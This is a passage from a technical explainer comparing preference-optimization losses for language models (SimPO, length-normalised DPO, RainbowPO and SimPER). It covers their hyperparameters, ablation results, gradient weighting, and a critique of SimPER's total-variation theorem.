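From the first training step, SimPO also weights each pair according to how the model scores it, giving the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. DPO starts with equal weights for all pairs.

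### Choosing beta and gamma

Meng and colleagues trained two families of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 3, in two setups. In the Base setup they fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chat data and then trained it on the responses that come with UltraFeedback. In the Instruct setup they started from a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, sampled five responses from it for each UltraFeedback prompt, and let a reward model pick the best and the worst. They later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct run with labels from a stronger reward model. These are the constants they used:

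| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Gamma / beta | Required probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The policy meets the margin when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by gamma divided by beta. The geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities is then higher than the rejected one's by the ratio in the last column. In the example pair, this ratio starts at 1.22. The best values do not follow an obvious pattern, and the margin for Mistral-Base is almost seven times the margin for Mistral-Instruct.

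SimPO's beta is much larger than DPO's, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 in the same experiments, because SimPO's beta multiplies an average over tokens instead of a sum. For a 200-token response, a SimPO beta of 2 scales each token's term by the same amount as a DPO beta of 0.01. In SimPO, beta sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between pairs below and above the margin. It doesn't set the strength of a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, as it does in DPO, because SimPO's loss isn't derived from an objective with that penalty.

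Suppose gamma divided by beta is 0.3, and compare a pair whose average log-probabilities differ by 0.2 with one whose averages differ by 0.6. With beta at 2, the gradient weights are 1.10 and 0.71, so both pairs contribute substantially. With beta at 10, the weights are 7.3 and 0.47, so training concentrates on the first pair, whose difference is still below the 0.3 margin.

### What dividing by length does to each token

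The sums and averages also differ in how much each token contributes. The next table shows the push on the log-probabilities of the example pair at the start of training, with beta at 0.1 for DPO, and with beta at 2 and gamma at 1 for SimPO:

| | Chosen, 100 tokens | Rejected, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, each token | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| DPO, whole response | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SimPO, each token | 0.013 | 0.026 |
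| SimPO, whole response | 1.29 | 1.29 |

DPO gives every token's log-probability the same weight, so a response twice as long gets twice the total weight. SimPO gives both responses the same total weight and divides it among their tokens. Meng and colleagues argue that long responses can dominate DPO training for this reason. *SteadyThought* (2026), which applies preference training to models that abandon lines of reasoning too early, also says that DPO's signal depends on length and that SimPO's normalised reward fixes this.

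Equal totals are reasonable when a response is good or bad throughout, but they work less well when the fault is in one place. Suppose the rejected response contains a false claim 20 tokens long. In a 50-token response, those tokens receive a combined downward push of 0.52. In a 500-token response with the same average, they receive 0.05, and most of the penalty falls on text that may be good. A rambling 500-token rejected response also gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 50-token one gets, which weakens the training signal against the kind of response that length normalisation should discourage. Each token in a long chosen response likewise gets little encouragement.

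A few tokens can also change the average substantially. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in UltraFeedback responses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most changes were between -2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. The paper attributes this to the gradient, in which unlikely tokens dominate. Under SimPO, a fall of 10 on one token would lower the average of a 50-token response by 0.2, as much as the initial gap in the example pair, but would lower the average of a 500-token response by only 0.02. When the rejected response is short, training could therefore achieve much of the reduction in loss by making one or two unlikely words even less likely.

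### Removing each part of the loss

To see which parts matter, Meng and colleagues trained the two Mistral models with SimPO, then without length normalisation, then with gamma at zero. The last two rows give DPO's scores for comparison. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

| Loss | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Mistral-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
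|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO, gamma at 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 15.6 |

Length normalisation made the largest difference. Without it, SimPO did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in both setups, and the models produced long, repetitive text. Removing it lengthened the average AlpacaEval 2 answer by a quarter for Mistral-Base but slightly shortened it for Mistral-Instruct. Arena-Hard answers became more than a fifth longer for both models.

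The repetition is consistent with the danger of training on summed log-probabilities, which rewards the policy for inflating the probability of long text. Meng and colleagues found further evidence in the trained models. Without length normalisation, the chosen response received a lower reward than the rejected one when it was shorter, whereas with the full SimPO loss it received a higher reward at every difference in length.

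They also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. A value of 1 would mean that average log-probability ranks responses exactly by length. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was similar to the SFT model's value before preference training. DPO thus corrects for length to some extent through its reference model, but less than SimPO does. Despite this higher correlation, DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than SimPO's in three of the four setups, by as much as a fifth.

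Another group's results suggest that length normalisation may matter less than this ablation implies. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which proposes a margin that adapts to each pair, reports separate runs of SimPO without length normalisation. These runs reached length-controlled win rates of 30.5 per cent on Mistral-Instruct and 42.4 per cent on Llama-3-Instruct, about two points below Meng and colleagues' scores for the full loss. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports identical figures, so it probably reuses those runs rather than replicating them.

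One possible reason for the disagreement is beta. If beta stays at 2 when sums replace averages, the input to the logistic function for the example pair is -80 before gamma is subtracted. That pair would keep its full weight for most of training, while a pair with the opposite lengths would have none. A beta in DPO's range would make both weights less extreme. A badly scaled loss could therefore be part of the reason the original ablation produced repetitive text.

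The losses in the previous section all contain an SFT term, and Meng and colleagues tested whether adding one would improve SimPO. On Llama-3-Instruct with the stronger labels, it lowered the length-controlled win rate in chat from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent but raised accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 55.7 to 64.1 per cent.

### The effect of the margin

Setting gamma to zero lowered the score by 4.7 points on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, which is less than the standard error of about 1.4 for Mistral-Instruct's raw win rate. The larger drop on Mistral-Base is unsurprising because the ablation removed a margin of 1.6 there, compared with 0.3 on Mistral-Instruct.

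Meng and colleagues also varied gamma in small steps on Mistral-Base. As gamma grew, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. A larger margin also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which fits the arithmetic in the worked example. The chosen average can rise only a little, so a wider gap requires a lower rejected average. The chosen average tends to fall with it because the two responses share much of their wording and style. Ranking the pairs more accurately therefore does not guarantee better writing, and the developer has to find gamma by trial.

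### A shortcut through shorter answers

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that length normalisation replaces one length problem with another. They conjecture that, for some coherent text, a model's average uncertainty per token falls as the text gets longer, because each sentence makes the next easier to predict. A plot of UltraFeedback responses shows this trend for base versions of Mistral and Llama 3, and the positive correlation of 0.34 that Meng and colleagues measured is consistent with it. Gupta and colleagues argue that, if shorter text has a lower average log-probability, a policy can reduce the score of rejected answers by shortening them, without learning what was wrong with them.

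The trend is plausible, but the claim that it leads to truncated answers is weaker. Training uses fixed pairs, so the policy cannot lower the loss by shortening the rejected response. If the loss counts the token that ends the response, training even makes the policy less likely to stop where the rejected response ends. Truncation would have to appear indirectly, in what the policy writes after training. Gupta and colleagues do describe SimPO's answers as terse compared with those of their own loss. But SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were 26 per cent longer than DPO's on Mistral-Base and 3 per cent shorter on Llama-3-Instruct, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to stop early.

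REFA's remedy is to penalise the probability of ending a response early. The penalty grows with how many tokens shorter the response is than the longest one for the same prompt. In tests on Mistral-Base, a stronger penalty lengthened the answers, and a moderate one gave the best win rates. REFA's main version had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8 per cent on that model, against 21.5 for SimPO, and 25.6 against 22.0 on Llama-3-Base. REFA also trains on several chosen and rejected responses at once, so these differences do not show how much the penalty contributed.

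### Length normalisation with the reference model kept

Compared with DPO, SimPO changes two things at once. It divides by length, and it replaces the reference model with a constant margin. Length-normalised DPO makes only the first change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\beta(a_w^{\text{ref}}-a_l^{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The superscript marks the reference model's averages. This is the SimPO loss with gamma replaced by the reference model's margin for each pair. With beta at 2, the margin for the example pair is 2 × (-1.0 + 1.2) = 0.4, while SimPO would use 1 for every pair. The reference model's margin is negative when it gives the rejected response a higher average log-probability than the chosen one, whereas SimPO's constant is always positive.

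Adding length normalisation to DPO closed nearly all of its gap with SimPO on Mistral-Base. On Mistral-Instruct it made DPO worse, so length normalisation alone cannot explain SimPO's gain there. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to length bias, which was strong only in the Mistral-Base data.

That explains why DPO would gain little on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it would lose five points. The starting model generated both responses in each pair, so its average log-probabilities for them are probably close and the reference margins small. Length-normalised DPO should then behave much like SimPO with gamma at zero, but it scored 21.7 and SimPO with gamma at zero scored 30.9. The nine-point gap may come more from differences in tuning, such as beta or the learning rate, than from the reference model.

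Beta is easy to set wrong in this comparison. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that length normalisation clearly lowered the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores of its DPO variant, which weights some tokens more than others. It also notes that dividing by length acts like lowering beta. For a 200-token response, a DPO beta of 0.1 becomes 0.0005 per token unless the developer raises beta to compensate.

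### RainbowPO's test of the components

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata et al., 2024) compared the parts of these losses in a larger study. It sorted the changes that various papers had made to DPO into seven components and added them one at a time. All runs trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own sampled responses, ranked by a reward model, and most made three passes through the data. The AlpacaEval 2 evaluation used two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B.

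Length normalisation helped DPO more than any other single addition. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9 to 44.3 per cent, and it shortened the average answer by a tenth. Adding a constant margin did not help DPO, with or without length normalisation, and larger margins made it steadily worse. An SFT term lowered length-normalised DPO's win rate to 39.9 per cent. Meng and colleagues had found a similar effect for SimPO.

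The study also contains runs of DPO and SimPO with further tuning. The table shows win rates in per cent after three passes, with the mixed margin explained below:

| Loss | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, length-controlled | Llama-3-70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, first version | 41.9 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
| DPO, further tuned | 43.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
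| Length-normalised DPO | 44.3 | 42.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO, mixed margin | 47.5 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 58.1 |
| SimPO, further tuned | 48.4 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| RainbowPO | 51.7 | 47.9 | 63.9 | 59.7 |

Length normalisation gains only 0.6 points over the better-tuned DPO on the first measure, less than the standard error of about 0.8. SimPO scores another 4.1 points higher, which suggests that its constant margin contributed more than its length normalisation in this setting. But length-normalised DPO scores slightly higher than SimPO with the second judge, so the result depends on the judge. After a single training pass, SimPO led DPO by 48.0 to 38.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but two more passes improved DPO by more than five points and SimPO by less than one, even with the extra tuning. Part of SimPO's advantage in short runs may therefore be that it learns faster.

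Zhao and colleagues suggest that a margin helps SimPO and not DPO because gamma takes the place of the reference model. If a reference policy's average log-probability were higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one by gamma divided by beta in every pair, length-normalised DPO with that reference would have exactly the SimPO loss. On this view, gamma gives SimPO the margin that DPO already gets from its reference model.

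The two margins can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues introduce a mixing weight $\alpha$ and use

$$\alpha\,\beta(a_w^{\text{ref}}-a_l^{\text{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\,\gamma$$

as the margin. At $\alpha=0$ this is SimPO, and at $\alpha=1$ it is length-normalised DPO. Halfway between them, the example pair would have a margin of 0.7. When they varied $\alpha$, an intermediate value gave a better win rate than either end, although the separately tuned SimPO run in the table still scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled measure. The mixture did not help DPO without length normalisation.

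The full RainbowPO loss combines length normalisation, the mixed margin and a factor that scales each pair according to how uncertain the reference model is about it. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted how quickly the learning rate rises at the start of training. Removing length normalisation from the finished method lowered the score most, from 51.7 to 45.7 per cent, while removing the mixed margin lowered it by about one point. The study covers only one model and one benchmark, and the researchers used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose settings and to report results, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Even so, the strongest loss they found normalises by length and keeps the reference model.

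## SimPER: the inverse-perplexity loss

SimPO still leaves the developer two constants to set, beta and gamma. SimPER, short for simple alignment with perplexity optimization, removes both constants along with the logistic function that contained them. Xiao and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The loss for one pair is the inverse perplexity of the rejected response minus that of the chosen response:

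$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}=p_l-p_w=e^{a_l}-e^{a_w}$$

As in SimPO, $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the corresponding inverse perplexities. In the example pair, the averages are -1.0 and -1.2, so the loss is 0.301 - 0.368, or about -0.067. If training lowers the rejected average to -4.0 and leaves the chosen average unchanged, the loss becomes 0.018 - 0.368 = -0.350.

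An inverse perplexity lies between 0 and 1, so the loss lies between -1 and 1. Once the rejected response's average log-probability is -4.0, making that response less likely can lower the loss by at most another 0.018. Raising the chosen response's inverse perplexity from 0.368 towards 1 could lower it by up to 0.632. In SimPO, by contrast, most of the reduction comes from the rejected response.

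Xiao and colleagues describe the aim as minimising the perplexity of chosen responses while maximising that of rejected ones. Taking the inverse is essential because perplexity has no upper limit, so a loss that subtracted one perplexity from the other could keep falling as the rejected response became less likely. When a response's average log-probability per token falls from -4.0 to -8.0, its perplexity grows from 55 to about 3,000, while its inverse perplexity falls only from 0.018 to 0.0003.

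SimPER has no loss hyperparameters to tune because it fixes values that other losses leave open. A more general version would replace $e^{a}$ with $e^{\beta a}$ and weight the two terms separately. SimPER sets $\beta$ and both weights to 1, which is a natural choice, though no derivation shows that it is the best.

### How the gradient weights each response

The derivative of $e^{a}$ is $e^{a}$ times the derivative of $a$. The gradient of the loss is therefore

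$$-\left[\frac{p_w}{|y_w|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{p_l}{|y_l|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Apart from $p_w$ and $p_l$, the bracket is the same as in SimPO. SimPO multiplies the whole bracket by one weight, which depends on the gap between the averages. SimPER instead multiplies each response's part by that response's own inverse perplexity. The table compares these weights in four situations, with beta at 2 and gamma at 1 for SimPO:

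| Situation | Chosen average | Rejected average | SimPO, both responses | SimPER, chosen | SimPER, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example pair at the start | -1.0 | -1.2 | 1.29 | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| Rejected response unlikely | -1.0 | -4.0 | 0.013 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Chosen response unlikely | -4.0 | -1.2 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 0.301 |
| Both responses unlikely | -4.0 | -4.2 | 1.29 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

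When the rejected response becomes unlikely, SimPER almost stops lowering its probability but keeps raising the chosen response's probability as strongly as before. Xiao and colleagues wanted this because they were concerned that other losses keep suppressing rejected responses and so damage the chosen ones.

The same weighting is a drawback when the chosen response is the unlikely one. SimPO then gives the pair almost its maximum weight, because the policy strongly favors the rejected response. SimPER barely pulls the chosen response up and pushes the rejected one down 16 times as hard. An average log-probability of -4.0 is extreme for fluent text, but even at -2.0 the pull on the chosen response is only a little more than a third of what it is at -1.0. A weak pull helps if the chosen response is garbled or mislabelled. But the response may instead be a correct solution that the policy would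 rarely find and has much to learn from, and inverse perplexity alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

SimPER also has no margin, so it keeps training on a pair even when the policy already ranks it well. When the rejected response's average log-probability is -4.0, SimPO barely trains on the example pair any more, but SimPER still trains on the chosen response. Its loss is then close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response's average log-probability, with a weight of 0.368 instead of 1. SimPER thus has a built-in counterpart to the SFT term that RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO add separately. This training signal weakens only when the policy predicts the chosen tokens almost with certainty, which for a fixed dataset means memorising them. In practice the developer stops training long before that. Xiao and colleagues made one pass through the data and still had to search for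 a learning rate.

Over a whole dataset, SimPER's loss is the total inverse perplexity of the rejected responses minus that of the chosen ones. The two terms do not interact, so swapping rejected responses between pairs would leave the loss unchanged. SimPER therefore uses a comparison only to label one response good and the other bad. It does not use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives DPO and SimPO their logistic function. This difference could matter when both answers are good and one is slightly better. SimPO stops suppressing the slightly worse answer once the gap in average log-probability is wide enough, but SimPER continues until that answer is unlikely in absolute terms.

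### When both responses become less likely

SimPO's loss does not change when the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall by the same amount, but SimPER's does. SimPER's loss is -0.350 when the averages are -1.0 for the chosen response and -4.0 for the rejected one, and -0.047 when they are -3.0 and -6.0. Since a lower loss is better, SimPER favours the policy that gives the chosen response a higher probability.

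This protection holds only when the policy ranks the pair correctly. Lowering both averages by an amount $t$ multiplies the SimPER loss by $e^{-t}$, which moves it towards zero. This raises the loss for a correctly ranked pair, where it is negative, but lowers it for a wrongly ranked pair, where it is positive. If the averages in the example were swapped, to -1.2 for the chosen response and -1.0 for the rejected one, the loss would be 0.067, and lowering both by 1 would reduce it to 0.025. Wrongly ranked pairs are common. In the test by Meng and colleagues, about half of all pairs were still in the wrong order after DPO training.

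Shared text makes such joint falls more likely. Two answers to the same prompt often begin with the same words, which training pushes up as part of the chosen response and down as part of the rejected one. If the responses in the example pair shared an opening, SimPO's initial net push on each shared token's log-probability would be -0.013, because the rejected response is half as long as the chosen one. SimPER would push each token up by 0.0037 and down by 0.0060, a net of -0.0023. This net push turns upward once the rejected response's inverse perplexity falls below half that of the chosen one, at an average log-probability of about -1.7. At equal lengths, SimPO's pushes on a shared opening cancel, while SimPER raises the opening's probability if the chosen response has the higher inverse perplexity and lowers it if the rejected one does.

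### Is the ratio of the gradients constant?

Xiao and colleagues explain SimPER's behaviour by how it balances the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. They use the identity $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$ to rewrite the gradients of DPO and SimPO in terms of probabilities. The rejected response's gradient then contains a factor of one over its probability, which tends to infinity as the probability approaches zero. They conclude that DPO and SimPO take huge steps against rejected responses, whereas SimPER lacks this factor and keeps the ratio of rejected to chosen gradients constant. On their conference poster, they summarise this as balancing the gradients by removing the logarithm.

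Dividing by $p$ does not make the steps huge, because $\nabla p$ contains a factor of $p$ that cancels the division. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token before converting the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token becomes. SimPO's weight on the pair also shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

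Whether the ratio is constant depends on which variable the gradient is taken with respect to. The next table shows the push on the rejected response divided by the push on the chosen one, both at the start of the example and after the rejected response's average log-probability has fallen to -4.0. The last row sums the pushes on the token logits, assuming that all tokens within a response are equally likely.

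| Gradient expressed in terms of | SimPO, start | SimPO, later | SimPER, start | SimPER, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Inverse perplexity | 1.22 | 20.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logits | 1.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

SimPER's ratio is constant in terms of inverse perplexity and SimPO's is not, as Xiao and colleagues state. The reverse is true in terms of log-probability. Neither ratio is constant in terms of the logits, which are closer to what training changes. SimPER's ratio falls by more than a factor of ten there, while SimPO's rises moderately.

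The practical conclusion that SimPER suppresses unlikely rejected responses more gently is correct, but it holds because the ratio falls. In log-probability terms, the ratio equals $p_l/p_w$, so it exceeds 1 and the rejected response dominates the gradient whenever the policy ranks the pair wrongly. For the pair with averages of -4.0 and -1.2, the ratio is 16. On such pairs, SimPER has the imbalance it was designed to avoid, while SimPO does not.

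Xiao and colleagues add that SimPER's gradient is smaller than SimPO's. That is true for the example pair at the start, but once the rejected response is unlikely, SimPER's weight on the chosen response is 0.368 and SimPO's is 0.013. Both groups trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the overall size of the gradient has less influence on what the policy learns than the balance between responses and between pairs.

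### The total-variation theorem

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theoretical account, based on two ways of measuring the distance between the policy and the distribution of chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a KL divergence from the chosen distribution to the policy, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that occurs in the data. According to their theorem, SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

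$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{chosen}},\pi_\theta)=\frac12\sum_y\big|\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no response in common.

Suppose 90 per cent of the good answers to a prompt are text A and 10 per cent are text B. A policy that always writes A has an infinite KL divergence but a total variation distance of 0.1. A policy that writes A half the time, B one time in a hundred and something else otherwise has a KL divergence of 0.76 and a total variation distance of 0.49. The second policy has the lower KL divergence because it gives both answers some probability, while the first has the lower total variation distance because it concentrates on the main answer. Researchers call this concentration mode-seeking. Xiao and colleagues regard it as desirable in preference training and present it as SimPER's advantage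 over supervised fine-tuning.

To simplify the proof, they drop length normalisation. The loss becomes $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, the difference between the probabilities of the whole responses. The proof first bounds the distance between the distributions by a sum of distances at each token. For an observed token with probability $q$, the distance is $1-q$, but the proof replaces it with $-q$. Its last line then reads

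$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}\;\geq\;-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\geq\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{chosen}},\pi_\theta)$$

The second inequality holds only when both sides are zero, because the middle term cannot be positive and a distance cannot be negative. Dropping the constant may have seemed harmless because it does not change where the loss has its minimum, but the bound does not hold without the constant.

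Restoring the 1 repairs the inequality. Averaged over the pairs for a prompt, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{chosen}},\pi_\theta)\;\leq\;1-\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]\;\leq\;1-\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is 1 plus the simplified loss, so lowering the loss lowers an upper limit on the distance. But for responses of realistic length, this limit barely constrains the distance. If a chosen response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its total probability is about $10^{-30}$. The limit is then within about $10^{-30}$ of 1, and the distance can never exceed 1 anyway. The token-by-token bound in the printed proof is even looser, giving a limit of 50 once the constant is restored.

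The bound and the distance also have their minimums at different policies. For the prompt with answers A and B, a policy that matches the data exactly has a total variation distance of 0, but its bound is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The bound for a policy that always writes A is 0.1, so the simplified loss is lower for that policy than for a perfect match. Even with the simplified loss, then, SimPER and supervised fine-tuning do not have the same ideal policy, although Xiao and colleagues state that in theory they do.

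Length normalisation changes the answer again. Suppose A and B both have 100 tokens. The chosen part of the actual SimPER loss then rewards the policy by

$$0.9\,\pi_\theta(A)^{1/100}+0.1\,\pi_\theta(B)^{1/100}$$

A policy that always writes A scores 0.9. One that writes A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time scores 0.997, because the hundredth root of 0.1 is 0.977. More generally, when all the answers have $n$ tokens and the policy can take any distribution, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to its share of the data raised to the power $n/(n-1)$. For 100 tokens that power is 1.01, and the best policy writes A 90.2 per cent of the time. On this calculation, the chosen part of the actual loss rewards covering the data almost exactly as supervised fine-tuning does. The mode-seeking behaviour in the theorem comes from leaving out length normalisation.

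A real model cannot fit an arbitrary distribution for each prompt, because the same parameters determine its response to every prompt, and the gradient weights influence which examples shape those parameters. SimPER gives a chosen response with an average log-probability of -1.0 about 20 times the weight of one at -4.0, while supervised fine-tuning on average log-probabilities weights them equally. SimPER therefore gives less weight to text that the policy predicts poorly, which is a mild form of the behaviour that Xiao and colleagues describe, but this follows directly from the gradient and does not need the theorem.

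The theorem gives no reason to train on rejected responses, because their term only loosens the bound. It also can't establish an advantage over SimPO, because it compares SimPER with supervised fine-tuning, even though the paper's introduction contrasts SimPER's total variation distance with a KL divergence that it attributes to SimPO.

### What happened to the probabilities during training

The training curves are better evidence for the mechanism. Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Base and Llama-3-8B-Base on UltraFeedback with SimPER and with SimPO at gammas of 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6. On both models, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell least under SimPER, and the gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods grew most.

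The smaller fall in the chosen response's likelihood agrees with the gradient, where the chosen response keeps its weight as the rejected one becomes less likely. Some fall is also consistent with the loss, since lowering the likelihood of both responses can reduce the SimPER loss on wrongly ranked pairs. The larger lead is less informative if it is measured in inverse perplexity, because it is then the SimPER loss with the sign reversed, and a policy trained on that loss should have the largest lead. A larger lead in log-probability would be more surprising, because SimPER's gradient on a rejected response almost vanishes once that response is unlikely.

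Falling chosen likelihoods are a concern mainly for tasks with one correct answer. Meng and colleagues suggest that one reason preference training often lowers GSM8K scores may be that the losses widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers without making the preferred answer more likely. In a mathematical pair, a correct solution and a wrong one can differ in a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", so reducing the likelihood of the wrong solution easily reduces the likelihood of most of the right one. Meng and colleagues also list other possible causes, including the training data, the training hyperparameters and the format of the test prompts. Xiao and colleagues attribute SimPER's higher GSM8K scores to its smaller fall in chosen likelihood. The higher scores and the smaller fall do occur together, but no experiment changed the chosen likelihood while holding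 the rest of the loss fixed.

On held-out data, the most common perplexity was about 1 lower after training with SimPER than with SimPO for Mistral, and about 2 lower for Llama 3. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SimPER generates more predictable and coherent text. But SimPER's loss directly raises the inverse perplexity of chosen responses, so it should lower perplexity on similar responses. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee quality, since repetitive text has low perplexity too.

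They also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its log-probability, as Meng and colleagues had done to check for length bias. SimPER's correlation was close to SimPO's and well below DPO's. SimPER and SimPO divide by length in the same way, so this suggests that exponentiating the averages did not bring the length bias back.

### Removing length normalisation or adding a reference model

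Two ablations changed parts of the loss. In one, Xiao and colleagues removed length normalisation, and in the other they added a reference model. They scored the results on ten tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of automatic tests hosted by the company Hugging Face:

| Task | Mistral, SimPER | Mistral, no length norm. | Mistral, with reference | Llama 3, SimPER | Llama 3, no length norm. | Llama 3, with reference |
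|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 27.84 | 25.37 | 27.31 | 31.99 | 30.08 | 32.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 15.83 | 1.66 | 16.32 | 41.78 | 36.31 | 36.71 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.99 | 41.76 | 43.99 | 48.62 | 48.62 | 49.30 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 30.12 | 29.87 | 30.54 | 33.80 | 32.05 | 31.71 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 43.95 | 44.84 | 40.74 | 46.03 | 45.37 | 41.53 |
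| MATH (competition problems) | 2.57 | 3.25 | 2.11 | 4.61 | 3.17 | 4.61 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 31.92 | 28.73 | 26.91 | 51.02 | 44.28 | 45.19 |
| ARC (school science) | 63.50 | 59.81 | 61.86 | 67.06 | 60.58 | 63.40 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 53.64 | 40.57 | 43.62 | 62.59 | 46.87 | 50.84 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 76.25 | 77.03 | 76.72 | 76.24 | 76.64 | 75.77 |
| Average of the ten | 39.0 | 35.3 | 37.0 | 46.4 | 42.4 | 43.1 |

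Removing length normalisation lowered the average score by about four points on both models. TruthfulQA fell by 13 points on Mistral and 16 on Llama 3, and Mistral's IFEval score fell almost to zero. A few scores rose slightly, including Winogrande on both models.

Removing length normalisation affects SimPER differently from SimPO. SimPO still has a usable gradient without it, but the loss becomes biased by length. SimPER instead trains on the probabilities of whole responses, which also multiply the gradient. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of -1.0 per token has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the response would contribute nothing. The model would learn almost exclusively from very short responses, and the low scores may largely reflect a policy that training hardly moved from its SFT starting point. The ablation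 therefore shows that a loss based on raw probabilities needs length normalisation to learn from long text, but it provides little evidence about length bias.

Adding the reference model also lowered scores more than it raised them. GSM8K accuracy fell from 51.0 to 45.2 per cent on Llama 3 and from 31.9 to 26.9 on Mistral, and TruthfulQA fell by 10 points or more on both. The gains were all below one point, on MMLU-Pro and BBH for Llama 3 and on IFEval, GPQA and Winogrande for Mistral. The paper also counts BBH on Mistral and MATH on Llama 3 as improvements, but those scores are ties. Small differences mean little here. The same Mistral model scores 33.0 per cent on GSM8K in the paper's main results but 31.9 in the ablation, and the main results include no estimates of how much scores vary between training runs.

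Xiao and colleagues do not give the formula for the version with a reference model. The most direct choice would divide each inverse perplexity by the reference model's value for the same response:

$$\frac{p_l}{p_l^{\text{ref}}}-\frac{p_w}{p_w^{\text{ref}}}$$

Both ratios equal 1 at the start of training, so every response would begin with the same weight, whether its average is -4.0 or -1.0. This would remove SimPER's discount on text that the policy predicts poorly. If the lower scores come from this version, they are some evidence that the discount helps, at least on these tasks. They would also be specific to SimPER and would not contradict the *RainbowPO* result, in which a loss with a logistic function gained from keeping the reference model.

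Neither ablation isolates what is new in SimPER, since SimPO already normalises by length and has no reference model. SimPER differs from SimPO by adding the exponential and dropping the logistic function and the margin. A run that kept the exponential but put the difference $p_w-p_l$ through SimPO's logistic function would help to separate these effects. Runs with $e^{\beta a}$ at several values of beta would also help, by testing whether fixing beta at 1 hurts performance. The ten tasks measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following with automatic scoring, so the ablations don't show how length normalisation or a reference model affects the quality of open-ended answers, which the UltraFeedback preferences mostly concern.

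## Other losses with fewer or self-adjusting hyperparameters

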